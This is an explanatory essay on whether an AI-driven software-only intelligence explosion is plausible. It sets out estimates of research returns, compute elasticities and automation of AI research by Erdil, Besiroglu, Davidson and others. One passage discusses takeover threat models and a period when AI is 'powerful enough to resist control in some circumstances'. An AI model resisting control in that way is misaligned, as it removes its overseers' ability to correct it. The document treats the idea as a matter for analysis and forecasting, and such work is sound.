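# Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Mechanize on why AI progress will not take off through software alone

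## What a software-only takeoff is, and what Erdil and Besiroglu deny

A software-only takeoff is a hypothetical period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software while the stock of computer chips hardly grows. Many forecasts in which AI overtakes people within a few years depend on something like it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think it is unlikely. They expect AI to transform the economy, but think this will take far more chips and data than exist now, which an economy already largely automated by AI will have to supply.

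Erdil and Besiroglu met on a chat server for Metaculus, a forecasting site, when Besiroglu was a graduate student doing economics research at Cambridge and Erdil was a computer science undergraduate in Ankara. Besiroglu co-founded the research group Epoch AI in 2022 and later hired Erdil. Matthew Barnett, their frequent co-author, worked there too. Epoch AI tracks how fast algorithms improve and how much compute goes into AI. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train models, run them and test ideas. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett were moving to Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

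### The loop on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI systems can do everything an AI researcher does, and a company runs as many copies as its chips allow. The copies find an algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run each copy. The company can now run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the larger group looks for further improvements. If the new methods also reduce the computing power needed for training, the company can run more experiments on the same chips.

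The first step of this is common. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu guessed that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper by the time OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o. But nobody has yet seen the whole cycle run without people or new chips.

Whether the circle speeds up depends on a race. Each improvement adds researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, described the race with a growth law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

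growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, roughly how much AI work a given amount of compute yields, and L is research effort. The constant θ only sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once; it falls below 1 if they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. The ratio r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort". If effort grows at a steady 10% a year, efficiency growth eventually settles at r times 10% a year.

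If AI systems do all the research using a fixed stock of chips, effort L is proportional to efficiency A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That exponent is positive exactly when r is above 1.

If β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, a rise of about 15%, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. This is the "singularity" in "software-only singularity", the strict form of a software-only takeoff. Real software would reach some limit long before then. If β = 1 and r = 0.8, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%. Efficiency still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

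Even with r above 1, growth may not seem explosive at first. If β = 1 and r = 1.2, for example, efficiency must rise 100,000-fold before the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value.

### What the authors found when they estimated r

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to measure r well before they argued about it in public. They and Anson Ho had good data for only one program, the open-source chess engine Stockfish. Its developers record how much playing strength new versions gain, and the three researchers converted those gains into savings in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

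For each of four other kinds of software, they had a single number for progress, an average rate over a period of 4 to 21 years. They measured effort by counting the people who published on the subject. They started from a very wide guess about r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that rate.

| Software | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.825 | standard error 0.15 |
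| Computer vision | 1.437 | 90% range 0.821 to 2.420 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward), practice needed | 1.583 | 90% range 0.459 to 3.673 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.542 | 90% range 1.279 to 6.897 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.077 | 90% range 0.245 to 3.095 |

These estimates are high compared with research in general; for the productivity of the whole US economy, the same authors estimated about 0.25. But only some of these higher estimates are above the threshold, and those are less reliable than the rest.

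A plain-language summary, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, calls none of the four medians above 1 statistically significant, which is right for three of them. The range for the fourth, SAT solvers, is entirely above 1, but the input behind it is weak. An earlier study had remarked that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, so the authors assumed that the software had doubled in efficiency every two years, the classic pace of Moore's law for chips.

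Chess is another reason for caution. Dividing Stockfish's growth in efficiency (55% a year) by its growth in effort (23% a year) gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full time series. The same crude division gives 1.45 for computer vision and 1.66 for reinforcement learning. Both are very close to the medians in the table, because one data point can do little to correct the crude estimate. Those medians could be off by as much as the crude chess figure was, and the data to check them do not exist.

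The available measurements also don't quite match the quantities that matter for the loop. The loop depends on the cost of running a model, but the vision figure measures the cost of training one, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. Even the chess estimate, the best of the set, measures effort by counting tests, which is closer to counting experiments than to counting researchers thinking. Epoch AI gave chess the most weight and still found it "very plausible" that r for software exceeds 1.

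In a later Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett wrote that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software-only singularity "might be about as likely as not". That seems a fair reading of the table. But they rejected the assumption that effort is the only input, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need compute.

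### The 10% figure

In April 2025, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil assigned only "a ~ 10% chance to algorithmic progress in AI accelerating tenfold" while compute stocks grew by no more than 2x. The faster pace would have to last "for at least a few consecutive months over the next decade". He and Barnett had put the current rate of software progress at three- to fourfold a year. At ten times that pace, a year's worth of improvement would take about five weeks.

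He thought this unlikely for three reasons. A researcher's job is messier and harder to automate than it looks. Progress needs experimental compute and data as well as thought. He also distrusted the idea of "software efficiency" itself, although he had helped to measure it. The growth law treats A as a single multiplier that applies at every scale, but he thought most of the important innovations take a lot of compute to discover and work only in large systems. If so, past rates of software progress are little evidence of what would happen once compute stopped growing.

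"These arguments are not very strong," he added, and he thought a software-only singularity was about 50% likely if they failed. His 10% estimate for the loop starting within the decade therefore implies roughly a 20% chance that his objections fail. He denies a software-only singularity only in the sense that he considers it unlikely.

Erdil's test is also not the same as r > 1, and the difference affects how far the estimates support him. If automation multiplied research effort a thousandfold overnight, the fitted chess values, λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, imply that progress would at once run about 15 times as fast, since 1,000^0.392 is about 15. Because r is below 1, the pace would then fall, but only by about 6% with each doubling of efficiency. It would stay above ten times the old pace for some seven doublings, or roughly four months. This is not a forecast, since chess is a poor stand-in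 for AI research and the thousandfold jump is invented, but it does show that an r a little below 1 would not rule out the event to which Erdil gives a 10% probability. His case has to rest on the other inputs to research and on how hard researchers are to replace.

Patel asked Besiroglu how probable a software-only singularity would be if AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at everything) arrived in 2027. "Quite high," he replied, "because you're conditioning on compute not being very large." Two years would leave little time to build chips, so most of the progress would have to come from better software. Patel said he had been treating the timing of AGI and the chance of a software-only singularity as independent. Besiroglu thinks they are linked. He believes AGI needs a great deal more compute, and anyone who gives up that belief has much less reason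 to doubt a software-only singularity.

### What they do not deny

None of the three doubts that machines will surpass people, despite their scepticism about a software-only takeoff. Erdil and Barnett wrote that AIs "will eventually outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable activities". *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) went further, claiming that machines can in principle do any task and that AI that fully replaces human labour is inevitable.

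Nor do they think growth will stay ordinary. Epoch AI's essay has broad automation raising economic growth to perhaps ten times today's rate or more, and Erdil called a "broader economic singularity" quite plausible in the same piece in which he gave the software-only version 10%. The growth law shows how both can be true. Let the stock of chips double every time software efficiency doubles, which is roughly how the two have moved in recent years. Research effort then quadruples with each doubling of efficiency, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above one half. The chess estimate of 0.825 falls short of the software-only threshold and clears this one easily. (The sum assumes that somebody can keep doubling the chips, which is where the rest of the economy comes in.)

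The three are not equally confident about how high growth would go. In the Epoch AI podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025), Barnett said he was "quite unsure" whether even a cheap system as good as humans at everything would push growth above 30% a year.

The date of AGI is harder to separate from the dispute over software. In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that AI would be able to do every remote job in about 20 years. He based much of this on AI revenue. He estimated that if revenue kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach the scale of the world's remote wages in about eight years, but he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000. A software-only singularity was the main thing that might have sped up growth instead, so ruling it out lengthened his forecast, though it wasn't the only basis for it.

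Barnett, who wrote the essay against the software-only route with Erdil, is the better evidence that people can agree in rejecting that route and still disagree about timing. On the podcast, Erdil's median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was around 35 years away. Barnett's was 10 to 15 years.

Since the middle of 2025 the founders have said little that bears directly on the question. The closest is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) rejected the book's sharp line between a "before", when AI is too weak to be dangerous, and an "after", when it is too strong to stop. They argued that most technologies develop incrementally, and that AI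 will spend a long time in between, powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. A takeoff lasting a few months would leave little time for that intermediate period, so the essay fits their earlier view. The essay contains no new argument about software feedback and no probability estimate. Erdil's 10% and Besiroglu's "quite high", both from 2025, are the latest estimates located from any of the three.

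## Whether more research effort can make up for limited compute

If AI systems took over AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed, millions of them might have to share the experimental compute that human researchers use now. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would soon hold back their research, because research effort and experiments are complements, meaning that beyond some point more of one helps little without more of the other. Their critics think better ideas and better-designed experiments could make up for much of the shortage.

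### How complements limit the pace

Economists often use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula for inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, L is research effort and K is experimental compute, each equal to 1 today. The weight α sets how much effort counts relative to compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If compute stays fixed while effort grows without limit, Y approaches a ceiling of (1−α)^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace.

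Erdil and Barnett admitted in Epoch AI's essay that they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. As an example, they used 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. That value implies a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of about five.

The table shows the pace relative to today's, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity | 10 times the effort | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited effort |
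|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (ρ ≈ −0.43) | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 (ρ = −0.1) | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

Erdil gives a tenfold acceleration a 10% chance. If the manufacturing figure is right, that could never happen without more compute. With ρ = −0.2, it would take about a thousand times today's research effort. The table also assumes that a thousand researchers do a thousand times the work of one. Epoch AI argued in a July 2026 report that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining it may limit even millions of virtual researchers. If so, every number in the table except the ceilings would be lower.

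A ceiling on the pace of research does not limit how far software can eventually improve. Suppose unlimited effort arrives tomorrow but can speed up research only fivefold, and ideas get harder to find as quickly as they did in chess (β = 0.476). If software efficiency now grows 3.5-fold a year, the first tenfold improvement takes about eight months instead of 22. The second takes about two years and the third about six.

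Erdil and Barnett wrote, without showing the calculation, that an elasticity of 0.7 would make any software-only singularity "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". The claim is right if it means that improvement stops accelerating, but wrong if it means that improvement stops. With equal weights and AI effort starting at today's level, 1% more effort adds only 0.5% to the effective research input, so r (the returns to research effort) has to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, 1% more effort adds only 0.27%, and r has to exceed 3.7. Of the five estimates of r that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho published, only the one for SAT solvers is above 2, and even that would allow acceleration only until efficiency had risen roughly ninefold.

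The arithmetic is correct if the elasticity is 0.7 and the weights are equal, but that doesn't establish whether AI research resembles a factory in either respect.

### Whether compute caused past progress

Erdil and Barnett's direct evidence is that, among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in efficiency, each around three- to fourfold a year. Besiroglu told Patel that traditional software improved by about 30% a year, roughly in line with hardware, and that AI did too until the deep learning era, when compute growth and algorithmic progress sped up at the same time.

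Patel doubted that one had caused the other. Success in deep learning could have attracted both talented researchers and money for chips, so the two would have grown together even if experiments mattered little. Erdil and Barnett had conceded that this parallel growth alone could not show how strongly compute and research effort complement each other.

Patel also pointed out that labs with less compute have beaten labs with more. OpenAI's founders worried about how much compute Google DeepMind had, and OpenAI overtook it anyway. Erdil replied that when two inputs are complements, either can be the bottleneck. A lab with plenty of chips and poor judgement wastes its chips, so a better-run rival can win with fewer. This is a good answer, but it weakens Besiroglu's argument that important innovations tend to come from labs rich in chips and seldom from universities. Those labs have also hired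 many of the best researchers, so knowing where an innovation was made doesn't show how much was due to the chips and how much to the researchers.

Besiroglu's other argument was that progress in algorithms and growth in compute go together because the innovations help developers use compute well. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made it possible to use more chips in parallel. FlashAttention computes one of the transformer's main steps more efficiently on existing hardware. The Chinchilla scaling law is a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. But an innovation that is useful for large training runs may not require a large run to discover.

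### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Later research largely supports Erdil's point that many innovations work only in large systems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without innovations introduced since 2012 and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed at small scale by less than a factor of 10. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total was below a factor of 100. An earlier estimate for the whole field, based on much larger models, was a factor of 22,000.

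Most of the gap comes from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. The other was adopting the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold, with the two changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with scale. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930-fold for the same total, with nearly the same share from scale-dependent innovations.

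If this is right, some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grew. That part would end if compute stopped growing. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used an earlier version of the results to estimate how much slower progress would have been without that growth. With training runs held at 10^18 arithmetic operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, instead of about every seven. Most of the gains even at that slower rate came from the transformer, so progress would have been far slower still without an invention of that size.

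This is the best evidence so far for Erdil's claim that past software progress is a poor guide to progress with a fixed supply of chips. But Forethought also saw how it could support the other side. If each new level of compute makes new innovations possible, AI researchers who start work after another large expansion of chips may find more of them than past rates suggest.

### Whether small experiments are enough

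An innovation that helps in large training runs may be discoverable in small ones, but Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, thought this was the exception. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago classified the main advances in language models by whether they helped at small scale, and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In their own tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three advances that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. They estimated the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold in large models.

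Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the history in the comments on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. The three largest advances that Josephson discussed were the transformer, mixture-of-experts (which uses only part of a network at a time) and multi-query attention (which saves memory). Greenblatt said that researchers found all three with about 10^19 operations or fewer, which would take one Nvidia H100 chip roughly an hour. The largest training runs when he wrote used some ten million times more. Multi-query attention was also the only scale-dependent advance that the Chicago team tested, and they measured its effect on training, although its purpose is to make models cheaper to run.

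The results from Gundlach and colleagues support Greenblatt on the transformer. Among their small models, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. A researcher with only small models would have seen both the gain and its growth. The Chinchilla rule is a better example for Erdil, because it and the older rule give much the same results at the sizes where the older rule was tested and diverge only in larger runs. But it contributed a 3.7-fold gain, against 352-fold from the transformer.

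How well small experiments predict large ones also affects an argument that could remove the compute limit altogether. Patel pointed out that research needs compute only to run experiments, and that better software lets the same compute run more of them. In the CES formula, L and K would then both grow with software efficiency. Y would grow in proportion, without a ceiling, and the loop would again depend on whether r exceeds 1.

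Tom Davidson made the same argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and considered an obvious reply, that perhaps the only experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs. If each such experiment uses, say, 1% of a lab's compute, no improvement in software will let the lab run more of them. Davidson answered that if this were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

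Josephson thought Davidson had overlooked how much the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small next to a frontier training run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. Labs may have kept up their progress because these mid-sized experiments kept growing, and that growth would stop if the number of chips were fixed. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggested that a lab could get around this by limiting the size of its largest models so that it could run many experiments near that size, though it would lose some of the benefit of scale.

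Davidson's point refutes the strict version of the objection, in which only near-frontier runs count, but not Josephson's milder version. Experiments that need less compute should raise the ceiling, but how much depends on how reliably their results apply to larger models.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Davidson had other reasons for doubting that a figure from manufacturing applies to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software-only takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days. The estimates also come from adding more workers of the same kind, while AI researchers would become smarter and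 faster as well as more numerous.

The economic estimates Davidson had heard of, with ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up AI progress by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the estimate. He thought a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because such researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones and optimise every layer of the software, while a washing-machine factory offers no comparable savings. He based this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

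Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Software progress of 3.5-fold a year would take about nine years to produce a 100,000-fold rise. The low end of his range matches Erdil's 10%, but Davidson did not limit his forecast to the next decade. He also said it was hard to know whether he disagreed with Epoch AI overall.

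Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably substitutes. Compute did get much cheaper and companies did use much more of it. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that fixed compute puts no ceiling on what more research effort can achieve.

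They then repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the largest models had grown so quickly, yet companies had not switched to using more people and fewer experiments. The estimated elasticity this time was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra research effort achieves nothing without extra experiments.

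Neither estimate is strong evidence. The second specification is better justified in theory, since adding the size of training runs to the first should not have changed the result if the first was correct, but its data are much worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the regression can only show whether headcount responded to relative prices at a given training scale. Headcount barely responded, but errors in the wage and chip-price data could produce the same result.

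A survey gives another rough check. Patel said that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. They expected about a third of their usual progress. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 implies about a tenth, and even an elasticity of 1 implies only 18%. The survey answer points to an elasticity of around 1.8 under the same weights, which would make research effort and compute substitutes.

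But the weights need not be equal. An elasticity of 0.7 also fits the survey if compute has a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.5, which raises the ceiling from five times today's pace to about 53 times. Davidson's ceilings and the ceiling of five are both based on equal weights, and changing the weight can matter as much as changing the elasticity.

Erdil objected to the survey for a different reason, which is that researchers who imagine losing most of their own compute assume everyone else keeps theirs, so they can still use what others discover. If the whole industry had a thirtieth of the compute, there would be fewer discoveries to use. Nobody has seen that happen, so the researchers' answers probably understate how much compute matters.

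Greenblatt guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress with human researchers. With fully automated research, he expected a slowdown of about 3.5 times, because the same chips would also have to run the AI researchers. He put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%, the same figure Erdil gives if his objections fail. Greenblatt's calculation includes compute as an input, but with an elasticity of 1, which rules out a ceiling by assumption.

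### A speed-up without a singularity

Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* credits Greenblatt with pointing out that the loop can still matter when it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips keeps growing. Each addition of chips then sets off the loop. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the total gain is 1/(1−r) times the gain from the first round, or about 3.3 times for r = 0.7.

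Davidson's calculator also allows for a research workforce that grows faster once it consists of AI systems. His quick best guess was that software would progress 3.3 times as fast as today and AI as a whole 2.1 times as fast. These figures depend on the number of chips continuing to grow, so they don't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's view of a software-only singularity. But if the overall pace doubled, AI would still be able to do all remote work sooner.

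### What would settle it

Two papers from autumn 2026 show that the evidence has improved little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and cites Whitfill and Wu. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI effort replaces human effort and leaves the full role of compute to future research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that targeted experiments are the best next step.

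Besiroglu told Patel that some labs have several teams working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and give them different numbers of people and chips. He said he would like to see the teams' results published, but did not expect them to change his mind much, because labs rarely let the numbers of people and chips get far out of balance.

The test needs a large imbalance between research effort and compute, as the table of paces shows. If a lab gave one team ten times the research effort on the same chips, the team would make 2.4 times the progress if the elasticity is 0.7 and 3.2 times if it is 1. Chance could hide that difference, but with a hundred times the effort the figures would be 3.7 for an elasticity of 0.7 and 10 for an elasticity of 1. AI agents make such a test more practical than when labs could only add people, although the lab would have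 to count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute for experiments. The lab would also need a second team with normal staffing and far fewer chips, to separate the elasticity from the weights, and it would have to check the resulting methods in large models. Neither team could use outside discoveries, or the test would have the same flaw that Erdil saw in the survey.

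## How hard it is to automate an AI researcher

The arithmetic about effort and compute starts from the point where AI has taken over research. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this will happen early. A researcher has to pursue a goal for months, keep track of a large and messy project, and judge which ideas are worth trying. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs done at a computer, so they expect AI to take over much ordinary office work before it replaces researchers. In that case, people would live through years of disruption before any takeoff began.

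Besiroglu gave Patel a rough way to estimate how far AI was from automating a researcher. Over the previous decade or so, the compute used for the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and AI had gained about one major ability for every three. It mastered complex games, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning and coding. He suggested that it might still lack coherence over long periods, autonomy, and a full understanding of images and sound. He thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before it took up a sizeable share of world output, which is enough for about one more ability at the old rate. The count is imprecise because nobody can say in advance whether coherence and autonomy are one ability or two.

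### Moravec's paradox and short tests

Erdil and Besiroglu distrust many impressive AI results because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers could multiply hundred-digit numbers long before any robot could tidy a kitchen. Besiroglu argues that machines overtake us first at abstract reasoning because evolution has hardly optimised us for it, so we are not very good at it. Animals have been moving, perceiving and pursuing goals under heavy selection for hundreds of millions of years, while advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old and chess is far younger.

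If this is right, winning programming contests is weaker evidence of other programming skills in a model than in a person. People who win contests can usually also make sense of a vague request and find their way around a large code base, but these abilities go together less in AI. Besiroglu's example in April 2025 was OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which seemed to be the best model at contest problems but not the best at helping people write code.

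Erdil had a similar objection to the tests run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Patel had cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every seven months. Erdil replied that benchmark tasks have to be compact and closed, with a clear score. In one task, METR scrambled part of a model and asked the AI to restore the model's performance. A person who could do that would probably make a good researcher, but an AI that can do it may still lack abilities so ordinary that nobody thinks of them as part of research.

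Patel objected that long-term planning is one of the things that separates people from other animals, so it must be recent too, and by the evolutionary argument machines should master it soon. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead largely because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from.

Neither of them asked whether Moravec's paradox implies that research is easy or hard to automate. Science is only a few centuries old, so evolution can't have optimised people for choosing experiments. The paradox is evidence against early automation only if research depends on much older abilities, such as persistence or noticing that something is wrong. It probably does, but the paradox can't tell us how much.

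### What the job consists of

In an Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks of medical scientists from an occupational survey and judged which ones needed only abstract reasoning, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. Six did, including writing articles and grant applications. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures did. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work needed physical presence or complex computer use.

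This is reasonable evidence about science in general, although the labels are guesses. It is much weaker evidence about AI research. The most important task on the list is handling toxic materials safely, and others include preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes, none of which AI researchers do. The task closest to the judgement Erdil has in mind is planning and directing studies, and he and Barnett only asserted that abstract reasoning is not enough for it.

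Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) provides a more suitable list. It divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching training runs for problems, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The ratings are subjective, and an automated lab might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues.

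### Why programming may go both first and last

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon without most programmers losing their jobs. They compared AI to compilers, the programs that translate readable code into instructions for a chip. Compilers already produce nearly all machine code, and programmers work on other things. A web page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls took a lot of custom code in 2000 and a few lines in 2025, but the number of software engineers grew over that period.

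On this view, AI will push programmers towards planning, testing and coordination, and the profession will disappear only when AI can do nearly everything a person does at a computer. Software engineering as a whole would therefore be automated later than most office work, even though parts of it would be automated earlier.

The forecast about code soon came true, at least at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck there. By September 2026 the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's account of the company's securities filing. One would expect a bottleneck in review from the compiler comparison. But unlike a compiler, a model that writes code can also plan and test, and may eventually review code too.

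*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) raises a different objection, about which jobs will be automated first. It argues that the leading AI companies are trying above all to automate their own research, and that other jobs matter to them mainly as a source of money. A job that is harder to automate may still be automated first if most of the effort goes into it.

### Mathematics and games since April 2025

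In the same interview, Erdil asked whether a reasoning model had ever come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. He said he had never seen one, and that even something fit for a Sunday magazine would have counted. Besiroglu added that models could solve problems isolated from their context but were poor at recognizing which directions were promising.

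Erdil's remark is now out of date. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found it. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

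Settling an old conjecture easily meets the low standard Erdil set, though it is not quite the same as inventing a concept. Besiroglu's point about direction has held up a little better. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

Besiroglu also said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish an arbitrary game from the online store Steam, perhaps one so new that no guide to it existed. The nearest test in 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out. When it launched in March, people could solve all of the games, while leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

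By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he gave a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard set-up. Memory may explain some of the difference between set-ups, since OpenAI had raised an earlier model's score by letting it retain its reasoning from one move to the next.

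These games are unfamiliar, as Besiroglu required, but they are much smaller than most commercial games and have no long campaign. Slay the Spire is a commercial game, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that within six months the best models went from struggling with it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. But players have been writing about Slay the Spire for years. Neither result involves a game that is both long and unfamiliar, so neither meets his test, though models seem much closer to meeting it than they did in April 2025.

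### AI research measured directly

In 2025 the argument had to rely on evidence from chess, contests and medical laboratories, but by late 2026 the AI companies were publishing figures on their own research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete only 21% of the longer tasks. Since they completed 35%, they seem to lose coherence more slowly than feared, but it's also possible that researchers hand over long tasks only when they look suitable for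 an agent.

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This is surprising if AI is better at coding than at sustained attention, though much of the monitoring may be routine. The figures cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which excludes deciding what to research, and they don't measure how much faster research became.

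Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, "collaborates", or above, and none was fully autonomous. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

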